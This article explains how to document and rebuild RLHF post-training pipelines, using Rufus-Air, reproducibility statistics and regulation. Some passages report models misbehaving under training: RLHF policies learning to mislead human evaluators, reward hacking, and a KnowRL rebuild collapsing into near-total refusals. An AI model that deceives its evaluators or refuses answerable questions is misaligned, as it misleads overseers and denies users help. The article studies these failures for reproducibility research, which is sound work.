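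A team re-running a pipeline needs the seeds and the container image but doesn't need the reasons behind the settings. A team extending the pipeline to a new base model will choose its own seeds, and mostly needs to know which settings mattered and what went wrong. Publishing the code alone therefore helps with re-running the pipeline much more than with extending it.

### A reason beside every choice

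Each choice should carry one of four labels for the evidence behind it:

- **Ablation:** the team compared full-size runs that differed only in this choice.
- **Pilot:** the team compared shorter or smaller runs.
- **Inherited default:** the value came from earlier work or from the software, which the record should name with its version.
- **Untested:** the team had a reason but compared nothing.

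Rufus-Air has examples of all four. It bases the search stage's advantage formula on an ablation and the fine-tuning learning rate on pilot runs. It takes the order of reasoning and instruction following from earlier experiments, and it puts RLHF last without testing that choice.

The labels take little effort to add, and they matter because no team can test everything. Rufus-Air had a fixed compute budget, and its technical lead had to decide which choices to ablate. A team moving the pipeline to a new base model is better off revisiting the untested and inherited values first. Even for values tested by ablation, it helps to record the number of runs.

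Chang and colleagues chose an open reward model so that others could use the same one. That is a sensible reason for the choice, but it isn't evidence that the model trains a better policy than the alternatives.

Every new version of the record needs to state explicitly which values it inherits. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked 41 releases from 17 model families for 24 kinds of information about pretraining. They credited a new release with older information only if its documentation stated that the information still applied. In 24 comparisons between successive releases, the newer release scored lower 11 times and higher six times. The audit excludes RLHF, but the report on a second version of a post-training pipeline could lose information in the same way if it covers only what is new.

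### A machine-readable entry

A written report explains choices well, but a program can't check it for missing values. AlignTune, a training toolkit from Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026), keeps a run's settings in one structured file with separate sections for the algorithm, model, datasets, training and rewards. It checks the file and reports errors before training starts.

The entry below uses a similar format for part of Rufus-Air's RLHF stage and adds the basis for each choice. A real record would have one such file for each stage.

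```yaml
stage: rlhf
starts_from: {checkpoint: search-agent, sha256: unreported}
prompts:
  source: HH-RLHF
  count: 75815
  identifiers: unreported
  basis: ablation
  evidence: other prompt sets harmed other abilities, no scores given
reward_model:
  name: Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B
  revision: unreported
  basis: untested
length_penalty:
  shape: linear
  applies_to: overlong responses with a positive raw score
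  threshold_tokens: unreported
  slope: unreported
learning_rate: {value: 1.0e-6, basis: unreported}
prompts_per_round: {value: 768, basis: unreported}
samples_per_prompt: {value: 5, basis: unreported}
updates_per_round: {value: 2, basis: unreported}
sequences_per_update: {value: 1920, basis: computed}
response_limit_tokens: {value: 30000, basis: unreported}
kl_coefficient: unreported
checkpoint_kept: {iteration: 29, rule: unreported}
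```

Missing values are marked "unreported" because many programs fill an empty field with a default, and a KL coefficient of zero would mean that the stage had no KL penalty. With a distinct word, a program can list every gap and block the run until someone fills them in.

The file should hold the settings that the program used, including any defaults it filled in. For example, the sample configuration of nano-verl, another training program, gives a KL coefficient of 0.001, but a separate switch turns the KL loss off, with a comment to turn it on for GRPO. Someone who copied only the coefficient into a report would describe a penalty that the run didn't use.

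The record needs the container image even when the settings file is complete. Lyngkhoi and colleagues built AlignTune on two training libraries, one of which modifies a shared library when it loads. Two runs with identical settings could therefore train differently if they loaded the libraries in a different order, so AlignTune has to keep the two training libraries separate.

### Rufus-Air's RLHF stage in the template

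The table gives what Chang and colleagues report about the stage, with the basis for each choice.

| Field | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | The result of the search stage | Set by the stage order |
| Place in the order | Last, to limit the time spent on a reward that the policy can game | Untested |
| Prompts | 75,815 from HH-RLHF, after a filter for broken responses | Ablation, without scores |
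| Reward model | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Untested |
| Reward | Raw score, with a linear penalty on overlong answers that score above zero | Not given |
| Algorithm | GRPO, so that the policy learns from its own answers, which DPO on a fixed dataset would not allow | Untested |
| Optimiser and learning rate | AdamW, 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Not given |
| Each round | 768 prompts with 5 samples each, then two updates | Not given |
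| Response limit | 30K tokens | Not given |
| Hardware | Eight machines with eight H200 GPUs each, and one more machine for the reward model | Not given |
| Checkpoint kept | Iteration 29 | Not given |
| Evaluation | Win rate on Arena-Hard v2 against GPT-4-0314, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge | Not given |

By the standards of the field, this is a detailed account, and it even includes failed choices of prompts.

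"Iteration 29" still needs some interpretation. The search stage runs an evaluation every five steps, starting at step 4, so the software apparently counts from zero. If the RLHF stage counts the same way, iteration 29 is the thirtieth round. By the end of that round, the policy would have received 60 updates and answered 23,040 prompts, about 30% of the set.

### What a rebuilder would have to guess

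Chang and colleagues' report doesn't link to code, weights or a container image, so someone reproducing the pipeline can't look up the missing values in them. Other stages offer some clues, and so does the public version of Slime, which THUDM's *slime Documentation* describes as the reinforcement learning framework behind GLM-4.5 and its successors.

| Missing detail | Available clue | Likely guess |
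|---|---|---|
| Threshold and slope of the length penalty | A chart of response length during the run | Values that reproduce the chart |
| Reward-model revision | The model's name | The current download |
| Text that the reward model scores | The stage aims at concise final responses | The final answer without the reasoning |
| Clip range | 0.001 to 0.003 in the reasoning and coding stages, which use GSPO | 0.2, a common value for GRPO |
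| KL coefficient | Zero for reasoning, zero and then 10⁻⁶ for coding, 0.001 for search | Zero or 0.001 |
| Sampling temperature | 1.0 in the reasoning stage | 1.0 |
| Advantage formula | "GRPO", a name that the search stage also uses for a version without the standard deviation | Standard GRPO |
| Unfinished answers | Left out of the loss in the reasoning and coding stages | The same treatment |
| Prompts that passed the filter | The number kept, and a description of the filter | A new filter that keeps about as many |
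| Seed | None | Any value |
| Rule for choosing iteration 29 | Charts of the reward and response length | The same iteration |

The length penalty is probably the most serious gap, because one purpose of the stage was to shorten answers. Suppose the penalty starts at 500 tokens, and a 1,000-token answer scores 6 while a 500-token answer scores 5. If the penalty is one point per 1,000 extra tokens, the long answer drops to 5.5 and still scores higher. If it is one point per 250, the long answer drops to 4, and training would push the policy toward the short answer instead.

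The phrase "linear length penalty" also doesn't specify whether the penalty can push a score below zero. Suppose two equally overlong answers score 0.5 and −0.5, and the penalty is two points. Since the penalty applies only to positive scores, simple subtraction changes the scores to −1.5 and −0.5, so the better answer ranks lower. A penalty that stopped at zero would preserve their order. The line of code that applies the penalty would show which version Rufus-Air used.

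The clip range matters less because each round has only two updates, but a rebuilder should not copy the reasoning stage's limits, because those are for GSPO. A rebuilder can easily fill in the KL coefficient without noticing. The GRPO example in Nous Research's *Slime Rl Training*, a guide to Slime, sets it to 0.001, so a rebuilder who started from that example would add a penalty that the original may not have had.

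An exact re-run needs the seed, since it may determine which 30% of the prompts the policy sees. A rebuild should not depend on the seed, because if two seeds gave clearly different models, the original result would be partly due to chance.

A rebuilder can check some choices against published numbers instead of guessing. For the filtered HH-RLHF set, Chang and colleagues give the average Skywork score and average length of both the preferred and the rejected responses. A rebuilder can apply a new filter, score the remaining pairs and compare all four averages before any training. A close match would suggest that the reward model, its chat template and the filter are about right, though a poor match would not show which of them is wrong.

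Settings that act only during training are harder to recover this way. Someone rebuilding the model could adjust the length penalty until response lengths match the published chart, but another combination of length penalty and KL coefficient might match it equally well. Models trained with the two combinations could behave differently on prompts the chart doesn't cover.

### How far other open releases go

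Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2024, set the standard for open post-training. *Tülu 3* (2024) noted that none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had released its post-training data. Ai2 published the data, code, recipes and evaluation framework for Tülu 3. The model list in Ai2's *Welcome to Open Instruct* also includes the reward model and separate weights for the DPO stage. The DPO weights let another team replace the last stage without repeating the earlier ones.

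Ai2 released the OLMo 3 model family in November 2025. Islam and Zaman place it among the releases with public training code and replicable pretraining data. Chang and colleagues took 3,109 coding problems from Dolci, the post-training data released with it. However, the documentation for one OLMo 3 reinforcement learning run does not give the step of the final checkpoint, only that it came after step 1,900. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), a study of how reasoning models use the word "wait", followed checkpoints from that run and could not place the final one on the time axis.

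Two releases from autumn 2026 are similarly open. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a mixture-of-experts model trained on AMD hardware and released with weights from every major stage. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss public project with models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The project released its preference pairs and the larger pool of scored answers used to build them, so another team can build different pairs without generating and grading the answers again. The paper's appendices include the judge's rubric prompts and a comparison of judge models.

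In *Domyn-Small* (May 2026), Angarano, Bertolotti and colleagues release the final weights of a 10-billion-parameter model and describe its post-training in detail, but they give only broad shares for the original pretraining data, such as 20% source code.

| Release | Weights | Data | Code and settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, November 2024 | Each stage, and the reward model | Full post-training data | Training and evaluation code, recipes |
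| OLMo 3, November 2025 | Final models and checkpoints from within training | Public | Training code |
| Nemotron-Cascade, December 2025 | Released models | Released training data | Settings in the paper |
| Domyn-Small, May 2026 | Final model | Broad shares for the original pretraining | Post-training recipe in the paper |
| Instella-MoE, September 2026 | Every major stage | Data mixtures | Training code, configurations, evaluation protocols |
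| Rufus-Air, September 2026 | No link | Names of 17 public fine-tuning datasets, but no list of selected reinforcement learning prompts | Settings and main software versions in the report, no link to code |
| Apertus 1.5, October 2026 | Every post-training stage | All training datasets with versions and licences, preference pairs and scored answers | Training and evaluation code |

The table compares what teams make available, but even a release with many files can omit an important value. Rufus-Air has the least to download in this group, yet its report explains some failed choices that weights and code would not reveal.

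Logs are a useful addition to all of these. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a study of model architectures, publishes interactive training curves and complete evaluation outputs with its recipes. A team rebuilding a pipeline could use such curves to find the step where its own run starts to diverge from the original.

### Model cards, Reward Reports and the conference checklist

The best-known documentation format is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. This short document accompanies a finished model and describes its intended uses, evaluation results and limits. It helps people decide whether to use the model, but it was never meant to help them train it again.

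Reward Reports, which Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues proposed in 2022, are closer to the template here. They document reinforcement learning systems in use, including what the designers chose to optimise, why, and how the system changed after release. A team could copy their habit of updating the document whenever the reward changes, but would still need to add exact weights, formulas and settings.

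Academic venues ask for more technical detail but do not require it. On the NeurIPS checklist, which *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces, researchers state whether their paper provides code and data with enough instructions to reproduce its main results. They may answer "No", and reviewers may not reject a paper simply because it lacks code, unless the code is central to the contribution.

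### What the EU AI Act requires, and who gets to see it

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which has the law as amended up to July 2026, divides these duties by audience. Most of the required information goes to authorities or business customers.

| Information | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation under Annex XI, including the training process | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
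| Information under Annex XII for fitting the model into other systems | Companies that build the model into their own products |
| Summary of the training content | The public |

The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) comes closest to a record of the pipeline. Its original wording covers training methods, "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", and what the model is designed to optimise for. Like the template, it pairs choices with reasons, but it does not specify fields such as the revision of a reward model or the slope of a penalty. A provider could plausibly comply with a description too general to rebuild the pipeline from.

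artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* gives the information owed to companies further along the supply chain. It concerns integration, such as input formats and maximum lengths, along with the type and origin of the training data. The public receives less again. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers training data, so even a full summary would leave out the reward and the settings.

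Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, covers the duties in the first two rows of the table and comes with a Model Documentation Form. According to *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm AKD, the form has sections on the training process, data, computing resources and energy use, among others. It marks which items are for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies.

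Open-source models are exempt from the duties in the first two rows, though their providers must still publish the summary of training content. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* explains that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones. These rules are a little odd for someone rebuilding a pipeline, because the law requires documentation for closed models even though outsiders will never see it, but does not require it for many open models, which outsiders could study and extend.

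Public pressure has not filled the gap. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. In the latest edition, from December 2025, the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index. The team made several indicators stricter and scored some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, for the first time (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

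### Why developers withhold details

Competition is the most obvious reason teams withhold details. A good data mixture or reward takes many expensive experiments to find, and a rival can copy it from a published table. Licences, privacy and the risk of misuse can also stop a team that wants to publish everything. A partial release often keeps much of the value of a full one.

| Reason | Partial disclosure | What others still cannot do |
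|---|---|---|
| Competition | Broad shares of each kind of data, or a delayed release | Recreate the exact mixture |
| No permission to release weights | Recipes, curves and evaluation outputs | Continue from the trained model without paying to retrain it |
| Dataset licences | Names, versions, terms and download locations | Obtain data that its owner later removes |
| Privacy | Hashes of prompts, with counts and filter rules | Read prompts that they do not already hold |
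| Misuse | Access after registration, or review by a trusted outside group | Inspect the material freely |

*Physics of Language Models* is an example of the second row. Its developers had clearance to release the weights of 16 models. They published the recipes and results for 48 other training runs, so another team can repeat them and compare results.

Licences affect how a team may use a dataset as well as whether it can download it. Chang and colleagues list the licence terms of all 17 datasets in their fine-tuning mixture, one of which, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, allows research use only. A company that wanted to rebuild Rufus-Air for a product would have to replace that dataset or get permission, and it would learn this from the list before spending anything on training.

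Hashes only partly protect privacy, because anyone who guesses a short prompt can compute its hash and confirm the guess. A team should therefore not assume that hashes of sensitive conversations are safe to publish. For prompts from a public dataset such as HH-RLHF, a list of the 75,815 identifiers would reveal almost nothing new.

Xu and colleagues require users to register and accept rules on acceptable use before they can access the final models. Registration also lets the project send updates to people who deploy the models. It won't stop a determined person from misusing them, but it adds little work for a team that wants to study the pipeline. Examples of successful reward hacking may need similar care if they would also work against a judge that other developers rely on.

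None of these reasons explains most of the gaps in Rufus-Air's RLHF stage. Chang and colleagues published the KL coefficient, clip range and sampling temperature for their reasoning stage, so they evidently did not consider such settings secret. More likely, someone chose by hand which values to copy into the report. Exporting the settings file for every stage would have taken very little work.

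## Checking whether a rebuild has succeeded

No rebuild matches every published score exactly, so the team has to decide how large a gap it will accept. It should decide before training, because afterwards it is easy to blame noise for a disappointing result. The check takes five steps:

1. Fix the evaluation. Score a public model that the original team also scored, and correct the setup until the two results agree.
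2. Estimate the noise, choose one main score per stage, and set the shortfall that will count as a failure.
3. Compare the rebuild with the original after every stage, before training the next one.
4. Repeat the cheaper stages with several seeds.
5. Read samples of the answers, and compare their length and the share of refusals as well as the scores.

### Fixing the evaluation

Chang and colleagues' report doesn't link to Rufus-Air's weights, but it includes scores for three public models that they evaluated the same way. A team rebuilding the pipeline can download one of them, GLM-4.5-Air, and check that it scores about 73.9 on GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions, and about 59.6 on LiveCodeBench in the team's own setup. If the model scores 60 on GPQA, the team's evaluation differs from the report's, and the team needs to find out why before comparing any rebuilt checkpoint with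 a published one.

Scores copied from other reports make a worse reference, because they often disagree. Chang and colleagues found three published AIME 2025 scores for Qwen3.5-122B, ranging from 89.5 to 92.9. For GPT-OSS-120B on Multi-challenge, a benchmark of long conversations, NVIDIA reported 58.3, while the benchmark owner's leaderboard lists 45.3. The owner changed the judge and 54 of the questions in February 2026, which may explain the gap. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of training with noisy rewards, also reports lower scores for Qwen3 than the model's developers published. The paper notes that this does not prove either side made an error, and it includes a script that produces the paper's scores.

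A report can also give two different scores for the same checkpoint. Rufus-Air's checkpoint after the instruction-following stage scored 71.1 on GPQA in one table and 73.4 in another. The finished model scored 90.0 on AIME 2025 in the RLHF stage's evaluation and 88.3 in the headline results. A team rebuilding the model should record which table it is trying to match.

In benchmarks with a simulated user, the choice of simulated user can also affect scores. The table shows how scores on the retail tasks of Tau2-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, changed when Chang and colleagues replaced only the simulated customer.

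| Model playing the customer | Rufus-Air (earlier checkpoint) | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 | Nemotron-3-Super |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1 | 57.0 | 68.4 | 68.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.6 | 74.8 | 73.7 | 82.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.6 | 80.7 | 75.7 | 86.4 |

Between the first row and the last, GLM-4.5-Air gained 23.7 points and INTELLECT-3 only 7.3, so no single correction would convert one row into another. The change also reversed the order of those two models. Scores do not always rise with newer simulators. On the telecom tasks, the same Rufus-Air checkpoint scored 84.4 with Sonnet 4, 75.4 with Sonnet 4.5 and 95.4 with Sonnet 5. Anthropic has retired the two older models from its own platforms, so the Sonnet 5 results are the practical ones to match.

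The software around the policy can affect the score more than training does. In the search evaluation, the policy keeps notes in a scratchpad and clears older steps from its context. Turning off the scratchpad lowered the BrowseComp score by 10.7 points on the same checkpoint, whereas the whole search stage of training had raised it by 3.0.

When the original evaluation no longer exists, the team should score the starting model as well as the rebuilt one, and compare the gain with the published gain instead of comparing final scores. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five published methods for making models more accurate. For one method, they used a version of the benchmark regenerated in 2026, and identical weights scored about 19 points differently from before. For another, FLAME, the rebuilt model scored 54.2 on a test of biographies,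 above the published 47.9. But the model given the standard training that FLAME was meant to improve on also scored higher in the new evaluation, so FLAME's advantage was 2.6 points, less than half the published 5.6.

### How noisy an exam score is

AIME has 30 problems, so with one attempt per problem, each is worth 3.3 points. With eight attempts per problem, each of the 240 attempts is worth 0.42 points. The 4.6-point difference between evaluations of one Rufus-Air checkpoint therefore amounts to 11 attempts out of 240.

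How often chance produces a gap like that depends on the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the average over endless repeats. Suppose an exam has $K$ problems, the policy makes $n$ independent attempts at each, and it solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$. Then

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i(1-p_i)}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{Kn}}$$

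where $\bar p$ is the average score. The two sides are equal when every problem is equally hard for the policy. With a score of 90% and eight attempts, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{0.09/240}$, or 1.9 points. The difference between two evaluations has a standard error √2 times as large, or 2.7 points, and chance would produce a gap of 4.6 or more about 9% of the time.

Real exams mix easy and hard problems, which lowers the noise. If the policy always solves 25 problems and solves the other five 40% of the time, its average is still 90%, but the standard error is only 1.3 points. Two evaluations would then differ by 4.6 points or more about 1% of the time. A gap that large would be more likely between the highest and lowest scores from several evaluations.

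A real difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. (The 2.8 is the sum of two normal-distribution values, 1.96 for the 5% risk and 0.84 for the 80% chance.) The table applies this to two models compared on a 30-problem exam, assuming the problems are equally hard.

| Attempts per problem | Standard error at a score of 90% | Smallest detectable difference at 90% | Smallest detectable difference at 50% |
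|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 22 | 36 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 7.7 | 13 |
| 32 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 6.4 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.5 |

Extra attempts at each problem make a score more precise even though the number of problems stays the same, so a change smaller than one problem can be real. Rufus-Air's AIME 2025 score fell from 90.8 to 88.0 in the reasoning stage, and Chang and colleagues dismiss the fall because it amounts to less than one problem. If both scores average 32 attempts per problem, their usual number for AIME, the fall is at least two standard errors. It could still be noise, but being smaller than one problem doesn't show that it is.

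Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much scores vary between random seeds by evaluating nine models with 20 seeds each. They describe standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. On a 30-problem exam with one independent attempt per problem, the standard deviation can be at most 9.1 points, so the upper figure is more likely the gap between the best and worst seeds. In their main table, the standard deviations on AIME are mostly between 3 and 8. They recommend at least ten evaluations for an exam this small.

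They then re-evaluated published models under one setup. The makers of three small models called Open-RS had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from reinforcement learning on several mathematics tests. On AIME 2024, the starting model averaged 28.7 over ten seeds and the Open-RS models averaged 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7, which are not significant improvements. DeepScaleR, which was trained from the same starting model, averaged 37.0. Its gain of 8.3 points is more than three standard errors.

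The machine and the evaluation program affected scores too. One model's AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. Another model scored 22.2 with one evaluation program and 17.7 with a second, although with only three seeds, chance could explain some of the difference.

A cheaper way to reduce noise is to score both models together, on the same prompts and with the same judge. Amatya and colleagues first measured a gain of 2.72 points for one released checkpoint, which was within the range that could come from scoring a single model repeatedly. When they scored the checkpoint and its base model in one session on the same 190 prompts, the gain was 2.68, with a 95% interval of 1.28 to 4.15. A rebuilding team can do this if the original team has released its weights, or in part if it has released its raw answers. Scoring the models together also avoids the risk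 that a hosted judge changes between the two evaluations.

### Variation between training runs

Repeated evaluations measure one model more precisely, but retraining with the same settings produces a different model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated its training with only the seed changed, which altered the initial adapter weights and the order of the data. Results varied between training runs roughly twice as much as the usual sampling error suggested. The paper describes this spread as the distribution of results from doing nothing, and as the baseline for judging every claimed effect.

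*What Broke & Why* gives the standard formula for how many training runs each side of a comparison needs:

$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between training runs and $\Delta$ is the true difference to detect. The book puts $\sigma$ at about 5 points for its own runs on one or a few GPUs. With that $\sigma$, detecting a 5-point difference would take 16 runs per side, a 3-point difference 44, and a 2-point difference 99.

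Other projects have found much less variation. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained models of two sizes with GRPO and with a new method, using three seeds for each combination. The standard deviation of the average score on six mathematics benchmarks, with 32 attempts per problem, was between 0.4 and 0.6 points. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, one run per side is enough to detect a two-point difference by the same formula. Three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation, since the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate, but similar results from four groups of three runs are more convincing.

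An average over several benchmarks is a better main score for a mathematics stage than one exam. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs ranged from 24.2 to 26.5 on AIME 2024, while their average over six benchmarks varied by only 0.7 points. With 16 attempts per problem, evaluation noise alone could explain the range on AIME.

Agent training seems to vary more. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared three nearly identical runs of an 8-billion-parameter coding agent, one of which used a different learning rate. Their scores spread over 1.6 points on benchmarks close to the training tasks and 2.0 on others. The team also evaluated its main checkpoint twice on every benchmark to separate evaluation noise from training variation. Reinforcement learning had added about 5 points, more than either spread.

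Runs with different seeds in these studies use the same set of problems, so, as *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* notes, their intervals leave out the uncertainty from drawing new problems. This omission matters less for checking a rebuild than for a claim about general mathematical ability, because the original and rebuilt models are tested on the same problems.

### Setting the shortfall in advance

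The formula for the number of runs assumes that both sides can be repeated, but the original pipeline usually ran once. If a rebuilding team trains with $k$ seeds and both pipelines vary by $\sigma$, the gap between the published score and the rebuild's average has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\mathrm{gap}}=\sigma\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}}$$

With one seed, the smallest detectable gap is 4.0σ. Three seeds reduce it to 3.2σ and ten to 2.9σ, but it cannot fall below 2.8σ because the single original run may have been lucky or unlucky. If σ is one point, the second team cannot reliably detect a two-point shortfall, however many seeds it runs. Three seeds give most of the possible improvement, and further compute is better used elsewhere.

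A team can choose a margin, the largest shortfall from the original that it will accept, and calculate a 95% interval for the rebuild's shortfall. The rebuild has succeeded if the whole interval is below the margin and failed if the whole interval is above it. If the interval contains the margin, the result is undecided. A team should not treat "no significant difference" as success, because a noisy comparison can miss a real difference.

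Rufus-Air's coding stage raised LiveCodeBench by 7.3 points to 75.9. Suppose a team counts losing half of that gain, about 3.7 points, as a failure. If it trains with three seeds and $\sigma$ is one point, the interval extends 2.3 points on either side of the measured shortfall.

| Average of three rebuilds | Shortfall | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74.9 | 1.0 | −1.3 to 3.3 | Success |
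| 74.0 | 1.9 | −0.4 to 4.2 | Undecided |
| 69.0 | 6.9 | 4.6 to 9.2 | Failure |

Setting the threshold at half the gain is a judgement, and a team that wants the model for a product might choose an absolute score instead. Some stages gain too little for any margin to be useful. Rufus-Air's coding-agent stage added 1.4 points on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal, and 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified. Half of either gain is far too small to detect, so a rebuilder would learn more from the training reward and the share of tasks solved during training.

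One main score per stage is enough. If a team compares 20 independent benchmarks and allows each a 5% risk of a false alarm, a perfect rebuild has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The other benchmarks are still worth running, with a wider margin, to detect damage.

### Comparing after every stage

A final score can look right even if a stage went wrong, because later training may correct or hide the error. If the original team has released its intermediate weights, as the Allen Institute did for Tülu 3, a rebuilder can test each stage separately by starting it from the original checkpoint. Running the stages in sequence, each from the rebuilder's own previous checkpoint, then tests the whole pipeline.

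It is usually better to compare the original's and the rebuild's scores after a stage than their gains during it. A difference between two gains depends on four noisy scores instead of two, so its standard error is √2 times as large. Comparing gains is better when the evaluation has shifted, as with FLAME.

Siri's *From Base to Reasoning Model* describes a rebuild in which the stage-by-stage scores pointed to a problem. Siri adapted the published recipe for SmolLM3, a small open model, to a Llama base model on a single machine. The preference stage was meant to accept examples of up to 24,576 tokens, but Siri had to lower the limit to 8,192 to fit in memory and removed the longer examples. In that dataset, the long examples taught the model to reason before answering. After the stage, the GPQA score in reasoning mode had fallen from 27% to 21%, while the score for instruction following without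 reasoning had risen sharply.

GPQA was back at 27% by the end of the longest reinforcement learning run, so someone who compared only the start and finish of those two stages would have seen no change. A six-point change on fewer than 200 questions is within the noise of a single attempt, but the removed examples are a plausible cause, and the comparison shows which stage to repeat.

Which stages a team should repeat with different seeds depends on how much compute each stage takes. Repeating Rufus-Air's 13-day fine-tuning run just to measure noise is impractical, but three seeds are realistic for its much smaller RLHF stage.

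### What earlier rebuilds found

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, an early open rebuild of RLHF, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reconstructed an OpenAI project from 2020 that trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They aimed to reproduce the trend that larger models write better summaries, rather than a particular score. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with four seeds each, and reported the failed runs too. They used the same learning rate for fine-tuning, the reward model and PPO, whereas OpenAI had tuned it separately for each. The trend reappeared, and their two larger models beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released.

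"The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO" lists more than 20 details that a rebuilder could get wrong. For example, many programs use the same token to mark the end of a text and to pad short texts to a fixed length. Training ignores padding, so it also ignores the end marker, and the policy never learns to stop. A rebuild with this fault produces summaries that run on.

Reading the reward from the wrong position is just as easy to miss. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the reward model's output was 0.65 at the end marker, 0.24 one token earlier and −1.83 a token before that. A program that reads the wrong position still returns a number for every answer, so no error message appears. They also found that OpenAI's paper gave the wrong formula for the initial weights of the reward model's output layer, an error they could confirm only from the released code. In a model 2,048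 units wide, the paper's value differs from the correct one by a factor of about 45.

#### A surprising result that depended on missing text

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (ICLR 2025) found that RLHF made models better at convincing human evaluators but no more accurate, and presented this as an unintended effect of ordinary training. A second team re-ran the code to build on the work. In the question-answering task, the policy reads a story, chooses between two answers and argues for its choice.

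At first the second team got the same result, with the reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time, so the team checked the code. It found that the program cut each story to about 480 tokens, usually too little to answer the question. The reward model saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story. The paper mentioned neither restriction. Because neither model could identify the right answer, persuasive wording was nearly all that training could improve.

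The second team then gave both models the full story, switched to a policy that could handle the length, and had it reason before answering. Reward and accuracy now rose together. When the team cut the text again in the new setup, accuracy dropped sharply, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore had a large effect, but the new policy or the added reasoning must also have contributed. The team corrected only one of the paper's experiments and did not repeat the paper's study with human evaluators.

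The original authors replied that popular reinforcement learning programs commonly truncate long inputs, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have too little time to check a long document. They maintained that the deception was unintended, but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended. Their argument that some real pipelines have these faults is fair, but it doesn't help a reader who had only the paper and would reasonably have assumed that the policy had read the story.

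#### When the algorithm's name is not enough

A rebuild that uses plain GRPO may also score lower than the original run because that run added to the algorithm. DAPO (2025), an open reinforcement learning system, is the best-known example. According to *What Broke & Why*, DAPO's plain GRPO baseline scored far lower than the full system and collapsed during training. The full system beat DeepSeek's R1-Zero on AIME with half the training steps.

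DAPO's additions to GRPO include a higher upper clip limit, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, and dynamic sampling, which replaces groups whose answers all earn the same reward. Rufus-Air's reasoning stage uses an uneven clip range and a filter modelled on DAPO's. A record that said only "GRPO-style training" would omit these details, and a rebuild that lacked them would probably first show the problem in its training curves.

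#### Five factuality methods in 2026

Amatya and colleagues did not fully reproduce any of the five methods. Three use reinforcement learning, and two learn directly from preference data. For each method, the table gives one important departure from the original and the result.

| Method | Missing or changed detail | Published result | Rebuilt result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Unreleased reward models and a retired judge | 51.2% win rate for helpfulness | 37.7% |
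| FactAlign | General-purpose training data left out | Gain of 24.8 points | Loss of 2.6 points |
| KnowRL | Learning rate in the released settings ten times the paper's | No collapse into refusals | 97% to 100% refusals |
| FactGRPO | About a tenth of the training steps | Precision up by about 20 points | Up by 1 to 3 points |
| FAITH | About a fifth of a pass through the prompts | Average gain of 1.2 points from PPO | 0.3 points |

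Most of these rebuilds changed several things at once, and each ran only once, so the table doesn't prove that the listed detail caused the gap. The explanation for FactAlign's gap has the clearest support, because the original paper also reported a slight loss without the general-purpose data. The FactGRPO rebuild completed only a tenth of its training and might have improved with the rest, so its result is weak evidence about the published method.

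KnowRL rewards a model for admitting ignorance. A correct answer earns 2, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 1. If the policy answers correctly with probability $p$, an attempt earns $2p-(1-p) = 3p-1$ on average. This exceeds the reward for refusing only when $p$ is above two-thirds, so on hard questions the policy earns more by always refusing.

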